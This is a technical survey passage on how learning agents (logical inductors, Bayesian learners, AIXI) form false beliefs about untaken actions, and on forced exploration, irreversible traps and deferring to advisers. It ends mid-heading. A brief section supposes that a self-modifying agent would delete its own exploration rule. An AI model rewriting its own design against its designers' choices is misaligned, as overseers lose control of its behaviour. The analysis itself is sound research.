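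As a remedy, William_S also proposed that whenever the agent faces a decision, the designer could give money to traders who bet on every available action, so that each action has a probability of at least some small ε. This was meant to make the agent start by regarding every action as possible, and to make the troublesome trader lose its wealth.

Eisenstat replied that the trader would lose nothing, because its bets on 10 are called off when the agent takes 5. The trader can lose money only if the agent sometimes takes 10, and it is not enough for the market to expect that it might. With ε at 5%, for example, the new traders would buy shares in "the agent takes 10" for 5 cents each and lose it all every day, while contracts on 10 stayed at 1 cent. The subsidy would avoid dividing by a tiny probability, but it would produce no evidence about 10. Spending money on the contracts themselves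 could work if it raised their price above 50 cents, because the agent would then take 10.

### Traders that predict the result of every action

A market can also be used to value each action without conditional expectations. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes a scheme in which each trader receives a possible action as an input and bets on what the world would be like if the agent took it. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) Each day, the algorithm runs a separate market for every action, and each market gives a probability distribution over possible worlds. The agent calculates its expected utility under each distribution and takes the action with the highest.

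To decide how much money each trader should have, the algorithm then recomputes what the agent did on every earlier day and scores the traders only on their bets for the action the agent took that day. The resulting prices for the actions taken form a logical inductor, even against traders who are told what those actions were.

This removes the division by a small probability, since predictions in each market are made on the assumption that the agent takes the action in question, but there is still no feedback about untaken actions. One trader might predict a utility of 0.5 for taking 5 and 0 for taking 10, while another predicts 0.5 and 1. As long as the agent takes 5, both have the same perfect record. If the first trader starts with more money, it keeps its advantage, and the agent never takes 10, which would show which trader is right. Benson-Tilsen offers the scheme as a natural baseline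 and says that it "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals", meaning false beliefs about untaken actions that survive because the agent does not take them.

### Does the agent prefer 5?

For most questions, the order in which the algorithm lists its traders has only a temporary effect. A trader listed early starts with more money, and if it is wrong about the rain, it can distort the forecasts for a long time. But it loses money whenever it predicts rain and the day is dry, so eventually it runs out. The wealthy trader in Garrabrant's example never loses, so its starting advantage permanently determines what the agent does.

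One could treat the order of the traders as part of the agent's character and conclude that the agent has made no mistake. An agent that takes 5 every day would then simply prefer 5, and a utility function that ranks 10 higher would be the wrong description of it. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a post written in the MATS research programme, gives some support to this view. It treats agents as predictors and suggests that their long-term goals are essentially biases towards certain beliefs. For example, an athlete might have so strong a bias towards "I will win an Olympic medal" that their beliefs about diet and exercise adapt to fit it. The post suggests that such biases might be modelled by the budgets of a logical inductor, which leave all but finitely many traders with negligible wealth, but adds that traders are not yet a fully satisfying account.

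A preference for 5 and a false belief about 10 lead to the same behaviour until something forces the agent to take 10. Suppose a fault does this on day 4 of the example, after the rivals have again bought 295 contracts on 10 at 1 cent each. Each contract pays $1, so the rivals gain $292.05 and have $295, which leaves the wealthy trader with $8. On day 5 the rivals can hold the price of contracts on 10 at about 97 cents. The agent then takes 10 without being forced, that day and every day after, and the trader that kept it at 5 loses the rest of its money. An agent that preferred $5 to $10 would have gone back to 5 as soon as the fault was repaired.

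The agent's prices also suggest that it takes 5 because of a false belief rather than a preference. Someone who prefers 5 can agree that taking 10 would bring a utility of 1 on Garrabrant's scale and still not want it. This agent takes 5 because it wrongly puts that utility at almost zero.

The criterion does not choose among orderings of traders, and a different ordering would have led this agent to take 10, as the preference reading correctly holds. But to pick a good ordering in advance, a designer would have to know which traders are right about actions the agent has never taken. Listing the simplest traders first would not be enough, because the rule "taking 10 gives nothing" is about as simple as "taking 10 gives 1".

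## The same blind spot in Bayesian learners and in games

A Bayesian learner can make the mistake in Garrabrant's wealthy-trader example even without a market. The learner starts with a *prior*, which gives each hypothesis about the world a weight. After each observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If two hypotheses differ only in their predictions about one action, their relative weights stay the same for as long as the agent avoids that action.

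### A shop that gives up on the better price

A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers that pay out at different, unknown rates. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) applied the idea to a seller who must choose between prices without knowing how many customers would buy at each. Even a seller who acts optimally on their beliefs, and accounts for the value of learning more, may settle permanently on the worse price.

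Suppose a shop has one customer a day. It knows every customer will pay $5. At $20, either half the customers buy or none do, and the shop gives each possibility a 50% chance. The shop values a dollar tomorrow at 90 cents today. Charging $5 forever is then worth 5 + 4.50 + 4.05 + … = $50, and charging $20 forever is worth $100 if half the customers buy.

Let p be the shop's probability that half would buy. It considers trying $20 for one day and returning to $5 if the customer refuses. A sale has probability p/2. It brings in $20 and proves that the higher price works, which makes the future worth 90% of $100. A refusal brings in nothing and leaves a future worth 90% of $50. The trial is therefore worth

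(p/2) × 110 + (1 − p/2) × 45 = 45 + 32.5p,

which is more than $50 if p is above about 15%. Each refusal lowers p, so once a single trial is not worth its cost, a longer series isn't either.

The shop's probability that half of all customers would pay $20 starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9 after one, two and three refusals. The best policy is to try $20 on up to three customers and, if all refuse, to charge $5 forever. If half of all customers would in fact pay $20, there is a 1 in 8 chance that the first three refuse. The shop then earns $5 a day instead of an average of $10. It never finds out, because both hypotheses predict that every later customer will buy at $5.

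Patience makes this less likely. If a dollar tomorrow is worth 99 cents today, the shop tries the higher price on six customers before giving up, and the chance of wrongly giving up falls to 1 in 64. A shop that considers only today's expected income gives up after one refusal, so when the higher price is better, it wrongly gives up half the time. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* finds that such short-sighted sellers, even when they know that one of two demand models is correct, can fail to learn which one and earn poor profits.

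The shop is acting rationally. Of all the shops that give up after three refusals, one in nine is wrong to do so, and each of them assigns exactly that probability to being wrong. The shop's policy is optimal on average over the possibilities in its prior, and that average includes some shops that lose half their income forever.

### Beliefs that others never get to correct

In games, the untested beliefs are often about other players. Suppose an employee earns 5 and could ask for a raise to 10. The boss would agree, but the employee expects that asking would get them fired and leave them with 0. So the employee never asks, and each year goes as expected.

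Fudenberg and Levine (1993) named this situation in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct along the path of play (the situations that actually arise) but can be wrong elsewhere. In a Nash equilibrium, each strategy must be a best response to what the others would really do, so an employee with this boss would ask.

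People can correct some of these beliefs without any experiment if they know other people's interests. If the employee knew that finding a replacement would cost more than the raise, they could work out that the boss would agree. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out that self-confirming equilibrium leaves out such reasoning, because it requires only that beliefs fit the outcomes players observe. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) added this reasoning in a stricter version of the concept.

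Experiments by patient players also remove some false beliefs, but mainly those about a single departure from normal play. The code of Hammurabi decided some accusations by whether the accused survived a river, on the theory that the guilty were more likely to drown. A belief that lightning strikes criminals would not last among patient learners, because one crime is enough to test it. A false belief about the river can last much longer, because to test it somebody must commit a crime and somebody else must then accuse an innocent person.

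The harm also depends on whether players know their own payoffs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reviews results by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer on Bayesian players who meet repeatedly, see every move and know what each outcome is worth to them. If each player's prior gives some weight to the truth (a *grain of truth*), their play eventually becomes almost indistinguishable from a Nash equilibrium. But this doesn't guarantee that they do well against their actual opponents. The employee's silence also looks like equilibrium play, because it would be the right response to a boss who really did fire people for asking, and the history with that boss would look the same as the history with the actual one.

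Even this result fails if players must also learn their own rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in any environment, any fixed, non-random way of behaving is the best response to some set of beliefs that experience never contradicts. The agent only needs to believe that doing anything else would be disastrous.

### AIXI and the fear of hell

A broader prior would include the hypothesis that the disaster is imaginary, which might seem to help. AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, has one of the broadest priors. It considers every environment that a computer program can simulate and weights each one by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. It takes the action with the highest expected total of discounted future rewards. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers have used it as a standard for what an intelligent agent would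 do with unlimited computing power.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. The choice of language has little effect on prediction, because it changes the number of errors on any computable sequence by at most a constant. However, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that this choice can greatly affect how an agent acts.

Their construction starts with any computable policy π, such as doing nothing. Let M be the forecast that AIXI makes with an ordinary prior, averaged over all environments. They define a new environment H, which behaves exactly like M while the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, H sends it to "hell", where every reward is 0 from then on. The new prior is

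½H + (ε/2)M,

where ε is a small positive number. The prior is as broad as before, because M still gives some weight to every environment. After rescaling, H has a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and M has ε/(1 + ε).

H and M make identical predictions while the agent follows π, so these weights never change. If the best possible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, disobeying π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε) to the agent, because H gives no reward for it. With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell and values it at less than 0.01. It therefore follows π as long as it expects doing so to be worth more than 0.01, even if every other action would actually bring a reward of 1 forever.

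Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version that also works for other sets of environments. This version pairs each environment with a twin that differs only in sending disobedient agents to hell, and gives the twin much more weight. An obedient agent sees the same things in both, so it can't tell which one it is in.

The dogmatic agent may never experiment, unlike the shop, which stopped charging $20 after three refusals. The agent's forecasts of what it will see and earn by following its own policy still converge to the truth.

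The languages that produce such priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say they should count as unnatural. But it is hard to say what makes a language natural. Requiring that any two acceptable languages can simulate each other with short programs would do little to exclude the dogmatic language, which needs only 7 extra bits to run programs written in the ordinary one when ε is 0.01. Limiting the extra length also requires someone to choose a reference language. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find natural languages by comparing how briefly each could simulate the others, but his method has no solution.

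These results undermine the main claims that AIXI is optimal. One such claim uses Legg–Hutter intelligence, an agent's average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score when it uses the same prior as the measure. With a dogmatic prior, it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses a different prior. For some choices of the measure's prior, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

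AIXI is also *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal. Given any policy and a rival, they find a point where the two choose differently and construct an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever after the policy's choice and 0 forever after the rival's.

AIXI is also not guaranteed to succeed at simple tasks. With a dogmatic prior, it can get stuck on any bandit arm with a positive expected reward. It can also keep using a method that predicts one bit in three correctly, when tossing a coin would get half right.

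The argument relies on environments with traps that the agent cannot escape. Leike and Hutter note that in environments where the agent can always recover from a mistake, the Bayesian agent's rewards approach the best possible, provided that it looks further and further ahead as time passes. Versions of AIXI that explore do better in the general case, but they sometimes take actions that they expect to be disastrous.

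### Agents that also predict their own actions

AIXI's hypotheses predict what the agent will see after each action, but not the actions themselves. The actions come from outside the world AIXI models, just as a player's choices come from outside a video game. A logical inductor, by contrast, also assigns probabilities to what the agent will do.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a Bayesian agent called joint AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that generate the agent's actions and observations as a single sequence. To evaluate an action, the agent conditions on taking it, much as evidential decision theory recommends. A program gains weight by predicting the actions well, and this can offset the weight it loses by predicting their results poorly.

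They test this predictor in an environment where action 1 always gives a reward of 1 and action 0 always gives a reward of 0. They prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, the probability the predictor assigns to the whole series of correct rewards falls to zero. AIXI's usual forecast would keep this probability above a fixed positive number. Joint AIXI can therefore fail to learn a trivial rule even when it sees the result of every action.

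Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions, because joint AIXI's own choices need not come from any program that it considers. The agent might never take the actions in their proof, so they leave open whether it behaves well in ordinary environments. They also find a partial remedy. The predictor's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the predictor learn any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the adversary chooses. This guarantee covers only the results of the actions taken, not what the alternatives would have brought.

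Meulemans and colleagues avoid the adversary by including the agent in its own hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a whole "universe" that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. Ordinary programs cannot represent such an agent exactly, so Meulemans and colleagues let programs consult an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. If the prior has a grain of truth, the agent's forecasts of its own actions and their results converge to the truth.

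When the agent is certain of its own choice, the conditional expectation for any other action is zero divided by zero. To avoid this at any finite time, Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of uncertainty", a prior that gives every finite history a positive probability. A prior can meet this requirement by including a universe in which everything happens at random. For the limit, they use a sequence of forecasts that converges to the final forecast, each giving every action a positive probability. They define the value of an untaken action as the limit of its values under these forecasts.

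This makes the value well defined, but the value depends on which series one picks. Suppose the agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and the other gets 0. The final forecast is that both will certainly cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues approach it through forecasts in which both defect with a small probability δ and otherwise both cooperate. Under these forecasts, the copy defects whenever the agent does, so defecting is worth 1 and the agent prefers to cooperate. One could instead use forecasts in which the agent defects alone with probability δ and otherwise both cooperate. These approach the same final forecast as δ shrinks to zero, but they make defecting worth 3, so the agent prefers to defect. As long as both players cooperate, the agent cannot learn from observation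 which series is right.

Accurate self-prediction does not guarantee good planning either. Some of these agents plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on predictions of their own behaviour after that. Meulemans and colleagues use dogmatic beliefs to construct a case in which such an agent never learns to act optimally, even judged by its own beliefs, although its prior has a grain of truth. This disproves an earlier conjecture that such failures arise only for exotic sets of hypotheses.

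### Prior weights and traders' budgets

A hypothesis's weight in a prior works much like a trader's budget in a logical inductor. The hell hypothesis keeps its 99% weight because it never mispredicts anything the agent sees, just as the wealthy trader keeps its $300 because its bets on the $10 option are called off. Adding a correct hypothesis or trader does not help, because it can't gain weight or money at the other's expense until the agent tries a different action.

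An ideal Bayesian knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it can be wrong about untaken actions only when it could not have deduced the facts. A logical inductor can also be wrong when a short proof would give the answer, as it was about the $10 option. However, it runs on an ordinary computer and does not need a prior that includes the truth.

A Bayesian planner also takes into account what it might learn. After the first refusal, the shop expected only $3.33 from charging $20 the next day, but it tried again because a sale would have shown it how to earn more on later days. Garrabrant's agent compares only the day's expected utilities, so it has no such reason to try the $10 option. But the Bayesian planner estimates the value of an experiment using the same prior that gave it the belief being tested. The dogmatic agent also considers what it could learn by disobeying, but decides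 that the information isn't worth what it believes is a 99% chance of hell.

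## Making the agent try every action

The shop experimented only while its beliefs made a trial worth the cost, and the agent with the dogmatic prior never experimented at all. A designer who doesn't want to depend on the agent's beliefs can make the agent take every action some of the time, however bad the action looks. This forced *exploration* removes the wealthy trader's advantage, but the agent will eventually try actions from which it cannot recover.

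### Three ways to trigger exploration

The simplest method uses randomness from outside the agent. Each day the agent draws a random number, and with probability ε (say, 5%) it ignores its estimates and picks an action at random. With two actions and ε at 5%, it takes each action with probability at least 2.5% each day. The standard logical inductor is a deterministic program, but Garrabrant and colleagues mention that one could build an inductor that receives a random bit each day. The method works only if the environment cannot foresee or influence the draws.

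A deterministic agent can use its own prices instead. If it assigns an action a probability below ε, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected utility. This is a probabilistic form of the chicken rule, under which an agent takes any action it can prove it won't take. Suppose the agent underrates the $10 option and would otherwise always take $5. Then "The agent takes $10" is true exactly when the price of that sentence is below ε. If the price stayed clearly below ε, the agent would take $10 every day and traders would profit by buying. If the price stayed clearly above ε, the agent would never take $10 and traders would profit by selling. The price therefore settles at ε, and the agent takes $10 on about that fraction of days.

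Under this rule, the agent explores an action only when it would otherwise take that action too rarely. A third method separates the decision to explore from the choice of action. For each day n, it uses a sentence Sₙ that refers to its own price:

Sₙ is true if and only if Pₙ(Sₙ) < ε.

The agent explores on the days when Sₙ is true. On those days, it takes whichever action it thought it was least likely to take if it explored. This evens out how often it explores each action, so with k actions, the agent takes each one at least ε/k of the time in the long run.

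Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate such sentences with a friend who owns a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that you will, your probability rises above 80% and the claim becomes false. If you become confident that you won't, it falls below 80% and the claim becomes true. The only stable response is to stay so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show a probability above or below it.

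A logical inductor's price for Sₙ converges to ε for the same reason. As with forecasts of rain, timely feedback also brings the price's average error to zero on any infinite set of days that an efficient trader can select, so the fraction of those days on which Sₙ is true approaches ε. If an efficient trader could select days with a higher rate of exploration, it could buy Sₙ on those days and make unlimited gains.

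An agent could also explore whenever some very late digit of pi is a 7, but this relies on the unproved assumption that such digits are hard to predict. The unpredictability of Sₙ follows from the logical induction criterion itself. However, Sₙ is unpredictable only to efficient predictors. Anyone with enough computing power to run the inductor can compute the exact price and know whether the agent will explore.

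### What exploration guarantees

Suppose that an agent's utility depends only on its action, that each action's utility is the same every day, and that no two actions have the same utility. A logical-inductor agent that explores in this way eventually takes the best action every day it is not exploring.

The proof uses the contracts on 10 that the wealthy trader sold, which are cancelled if the agent takes 5. Suppose the price were below 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a contract on each of those days and gain at least 10 cents whenever the agent took 10. Nobody can efficiently pick out the days when the agent won't explore, so the agent would take 10 on at least about 2.5% of the selected days, and the trader's gains would grow without limit. The same argument works for any price below $1, so the expected utility of taking 10 converges to 1. The expected utility of taking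 5 converges to 0.5, and once both estimates are within 0.25 of the truth, the agent ranks the actions correctly.

In the wealthy trader's market, one exploration is enough for the agent to start taking 10 by choice. Suppose the rivals spend their $3 on 300 contracts at 1 cent each, and that day the agent explores and takes 10. The rivals make a profit of 99 cents on each contract, so they now have $300 and the wealthy trader has $3. The next day they can hold the price of contracts on 10 at about 99 cents, and the agent takes 10 by choice. If a random draw triggers exploration, the agent can expect to wait about 40 days before it explores and takes 10.

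Exploration also limits how much dividing by a small probability magnifies pricing errors. The pricing error that changed the estimated utility of a very rare action by 0.5 changes it by only 0.02 if the agent takes the action 2.5% of the time. A smaller ε wastes fewer days but makes the estimates more sensitive to pricing errors and gives traders fewer chances to correct those errors.

The theorem also covers a causal version of the agent, which values an action by its expected utility given that the agent explores and takes that action. Exploration then works like a randomised trial, because the agent's reasons for choosing an action can't affect whether it explores. In both versions, the theorem assumes that an action yields the same utility whether the agent chose it or took it while exploring. The theorem also puts no limit on how long the agent takes to learn.

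### Learning from simpler agents

An agent with only one decision to make cannot explore first and choose later. A comment on *Musings on Exploration*, a post arguing against forced exploration, offers a way around this. As the commenter understood it, a logical-inductor agent learns mostly from exploration by similar but simpler agents, not from its own.

This is possible because day n can stand for a separate agent rather than a day in one agent's life. Each agent has run its inductor for n steps and faces a single choice between $5 and $10. A later agent can then work out what the simpler agents did and earned, since these are mathematical facts. In the commenter's illustration, an agent with a brain of size 10¹⁰⁰⁰ simulates one with a brain of size 10⁹⁹⁹ facing the same choice. Some of the simpler agents explored and took $10, so the larger agent can learn what that pays before making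 its only decision.

The reply was that this lets an agent learn sooner but does not make it explore less. The rule applies to every agent in the series, including those that already know the answer. If ε is 5%, about one agent in 40 will take $5 on its only decision despite knowing that $10 is better. The commenter accepted that any one agent might explore with irreversible results, but pointed out that few would. If the wrong action is fatal, most of the group would survive, but an agent whose survival matters might be one of the few that don't.

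### The cost of exploring

The ordinary cost is easy to calculate. An agent that takes each of k actions a fraction ε/k of the time through exploration loses, per round,

(ε/k) × (the sum of the gaps between the best action's utility and each other action's).

With ε at 5%, an agent choosing between $5 and $10 loses 0.025 × 0.5 = 0.0125 a day by exploring. The agent that never explored lost 0.5 a day, so forced exploration is well worth it here.

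The calculation changes when a mistake is permanent. *Musings on Exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downwards when close to the ground and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. If the agent has a chance q of exploring into a fatal action each round, its chance of surviving N rounds is

(1 − q)ᴺ.

With q at 2.5%, this is 8% after 100 rounds. With q at 0.1%, it is 90% after 100 rounds, 37% after 1,000 and less than 0.005% after 10,000, so lowering q only postpones the disaster. The post also notes that the usual setting for logical-inductor agents hides this problem, because it scores each round separately and an action in one round cannot ruin later ones.

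No learning method can avoid every trap without help. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible environments. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 each round, and taking action b even once reduces every later reward to 0. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has no evidence to guide its first choice, and either action would eliminate all later reward in one of the two environments. Research on learning agents commonly assumes either that there are no traps or that the agent starts afresh after each episode. Kosoy observes that algorithms designed for the second assumption eventually enter every trap they encounter if they work in sufficiently general environments.

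### Why optimal learners risk destruction

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that a wide class of agents, called *asymptotically optimal*, cannot learn everything they need and stay safe, even with a cleverer method than random exploration. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best that any agent could achieve from its current position. This is a weak requirement, because an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal once it does as well as the trap allows.

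The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning no course of action that brings the agent ever closer to maximal rewards forever. For any given event, an asymptotically optimal agent will then, with probability 1, either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or "incapacitated". Cohen and colleagues use this word because a real-world agent would have to lose a great deal of its power to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

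The proof assumes that the agent has tried some plan n times in a recurring situation and never tries it again. A second environment behaves exactly like the real one until the agent carries out the plan for the (n + 1)th time, then gives the maximum reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen distinguishes the two environments, so if it never repeats the plan, it falls short of the optimum in the second one, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one of those plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows.

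A strong belief in hell stopped Leike and Hutter's agent from exploring, but the imagined heaven has the opposite effect, because an agent must keep exploring to meet a guarantee that covers every possible heaven. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to rule out that possibility.

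The theorem applies to methods that look much more careful than random exploration. In *Thompson sampling*, an agent repeatedly draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that this method is asymptotically optimal, and that the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds if it can recover from mistakes. Without that condition, Thompson sampling ends in the agent's destruction or incapacity.

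### Exploring less and less

Since exploration is most useful early on, an agent might gradually reduce it, but it may then explore too little when it faces rare kinds of choices. Suppose it explores with probability 1/n on day n. The expected number of explorations over all days is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. But if a certain kind of choice arises only on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the expected number on those days is 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + …, or about 0.11, so the agent will probably never explore when it faces that choice.

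*Density Zero Exploration* sets out a solution that it credits to Garrabrant. The agent gives a positive weight p(X) to every set X of days that an efficient program can recognise, with weights that add up to 1. On the kth day in X, it explores with a probability of at least p(X)/k. Suppose the weights are 1/2 for the set of all days, 1/4 for even days and 1/8 for days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Ignoring all other sets, the probability of exploring on day 1,000 is

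0.5/1,000 + 0.25/500 + 0.125/3,

which is about 4.3%. On day 1,001, it is only 0.05%. The expected number of explorations is infinite within each infinite set, but the overall rate still falls to zero.

If exploration depends on self-referential sentences instead of random draws, the agent also needs prompt feedback. With it, the agent cannot stop exploring altogether. If it did, the price of the exploration sentence on day n would have to stay at about 1/n or above, and a trader could make unlimited gains by selling one share every day and never having to pay out. According to *a difficulty with density zero exploration*, this argument fails if the agent learns only much later whether it explored. A trader that sold every day would build up unlimited possible debts before the first bets were settled. If it sold only on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it would earn about 11 cents in total,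 which the criterion allows.

Reducing exploration does not remove the danger from traps either. Suppose the agent's chance of exploring into a fatal action is 1/2 on the first occasion, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. Its chance of surviving N occasions is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × N/(N + 1) = 1/(N + 1),

which still falls to zero. With independent random draws, this happens whenever the probabilities have an infinite sum. If the sum is finite, the agent may survive forever, but it may also never try the action and so never find out that it was good. No schedule both guarantees that the agent tries every harmless action infinitely often and keeps it from ever trying a fatal one, unless the agent can tell them apart in advance.

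### Exploring only when the information is worth it

*Musings on Exploration* argues that an agent should explore only when it expects the information to be worth more than what it loses by exploring and doesn't expect to fall into a trap. AIXI already works this way, and the post recommends trying to make logical-inductor agents do the same. They would then need a utility that adds up over many rounds, so that what they learn in one round could increase their utility in later rounds.

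Like the shop, such an agent can stop too soon. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, action 0 always pays 1/2, while action 1 pays 0 until some unknown day and 1 from then on. The agent gives a 50% chance to the possibility that this day never comes and a 25% chance to the possibility that action 1 pays from the start. It values a reward tomorrow at 90% of the same reward today, and measures values on a scale where a reward of 1 every day is worth 1. Trying action 1 on the first day and returning to action 0 if it fails is worth

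0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

compared with 0.5 for never trying. Now suppose the agent tries action 1 on day 100 and gets nothing. It is then 102/103 sure that action 1 will never pay, and another trial is worth at most 0.455. It returns to action 0 for good. If action 1 starts paying on day 150, the agent will earn half of what it could have earned for the rest of its life.

Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring. A dogmatic prior is more worrying, since it can stop an agent from testing even harmless actions. *Musings on Exploration* replies that this should rarely matter in practice, because an agent can find evidence of most real dangers without taking the dangerous action. For example, it could learn about nuclear weapons from small tests in uninhabited areas, and about a dangerous particle accelerator from experiments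 at lower energies. A world in which one action is disastrous and nothing else gives evidence of the danger needs an extra physical law, so a prior that favours simple worlds would give it less weight.

A commenter on the post disagreed that the evidence would usually be available. Suppose the only escape from the heat death of the universe is a controlled collapse of the vacuum, and the experiments needed to learn how to control it might set off an uncontrolled one. The agent would have no safe way to find out whether they would. The commenter thought designers could not expect an agent to deal with every trap, and should aim for one that acts optimally given the designers' own beliefs.

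Computing power is another obstacle. The commenter believed, without being certain of the proof, that no planner can weigh all future information optimally in polynomial time, even when it considers only a finite number of simple environments. A form of Thompson sampling does run in polynomial time. A bounded agent may therefore have to explore by a cruder rule because it cannot calculate what the information is worth.

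### Asking an adviser

An agent can also learn about traps from someone who already knows how to avoid them. In Kosoy's scheme, the agent either acts for itself each round or delegates to an adviser and watches what the adviser does. The adviser must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of taking the best action. In the example with two environments, the agent delegates in the first round. If the adviser takes action a, the agent knows that b is fatal and can act for itself from then on.

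The general algorithm divides time into intervals. At the start of each, the agent draws a hypothesis about the environment and the adviser from its current beliefs, then follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a set threshold. Before each action, it checks the remaining hypotheses. If the adviser would never take the action under at least one of them, the action might be a trap, so the agent delegates to the adviser.

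Kosoy proves that if the agent cares about roughly the next T rounds, its total regret grows like T^(3/4) and the number of delegations like T^(1/4). Ignoring constant factors, the agent has a regret of 1,000 and delegates 10 times over 10,000 rounds, and has a regret of 1 million and delegates 100 times over 100 million rounds, so its average regret per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. An earlier version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also used the adviser to teach the agent what to value.

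The proof covers only a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must choose T in advance. It also makes a strong assumption about the adviser, who must never sacrifice long-term value. If a disaster could strike at any moment, every delay loses some expected value, so the adviser must already know the best way to prevent the disaster.

Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that can learn in any computable environment with a mentor that may be far from optimal. Mentee is more likely to defer to its mentor when it expects to learn more by deferring. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it defers falls to zero, provided that it doesn't look further and further ahead as time passes. In a simple test environment with a trap and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal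 agents. But Mentee is an idealised Bayesian that no computer could run exactly, and it isn't guaranteed to discover good actions that its mentor never tries.

### Would an agent keep its own exploration?

An agent that can rewrite its own program might delete the exploration rule. *Musings on Exploration* predicts that any sufficiently developed agent will do this, because exploring can be catastrophic. AIXI, for instance, believes that its usual policy is worth more than the same policy with forced exploration added.

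Another commenter was unconvinced and argued that an agent would keep exploration if it were useful and the agent could recognise this. An agent that uses the chicken rule might see that without the rule it could no longer reason about the actions it doesn't take. The commenter also warned against assuming that the two cases are alike. Current theories of which agents would preserve their own design rely heavily on a theorem about proof that fails if "provable" is replaced by "at least 95% probable".

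Whether the agent in the wealthy trader's market keeps the exploration rule depends on what it counts as useful. It believes that taking 10 gives it almost no utility, so it estimates that exploration lowers its expected utility by about 0.012 a day. If it considers only each day's expected utility, it will remove the rule just when it most needs it. It would also remove the rule after learning the truth, since exploration would then lower its expected utility by 0.0125 a day and teach it nothing new. To keep the rule, it would have to value the chance that its present estimates are wrong, which it doesn't do when it compares actions each day.

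### The objection to requiring randomness

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer acknowledge in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) that exploration through random choice could repair an agent based on a logical inductor, and that artificial agents can nearly always randomise in practice. To predict such an agent, an adversary would need its source code, the exact state of its machine and every noisy input it receives, such as a video stream. But they can imagine agents without any independent source of randomness, and they find it odd for a theory of learning to depend on such agents being rare.

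They also object to the standard that usually justifies randomising, which is to keep regret low. In their example, an agent chooses action 1 with probability p, and the rewards depend on p itself. Action 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and action 2 always pays p/4 more than that. The agent's expected reward is

1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p) × p/4,

which rises from 1/4 when p is 0 to 3/4 when p is 1. Its regret, the gap between this and what action 2 pays, is p²/4. An agent that minimises regret therefore never takes action 1. It has no regret and earns 1/4, while an agent that always takes action 1 has a regret of 1/4 and earns 3/4.

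## When a predictor can tell exploring from choosing

An agent that explores learns what happens when it takes an action at random. It can rely on what it learns only if the action has the same result when it takes the action habitually, as the theorem on exploration assumed. This assumption can fail when others form expectations about what the agent will do.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Suppose the car decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers can't tell which it has chosen. On careful days it has fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys, so it learns to drive carefully every day. Other drivers then discover that they can safely cut in front of it. Its journeys become much longer than on the earlier careful days, and some of the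 safety benefit disappears.

### Newcomb's problem

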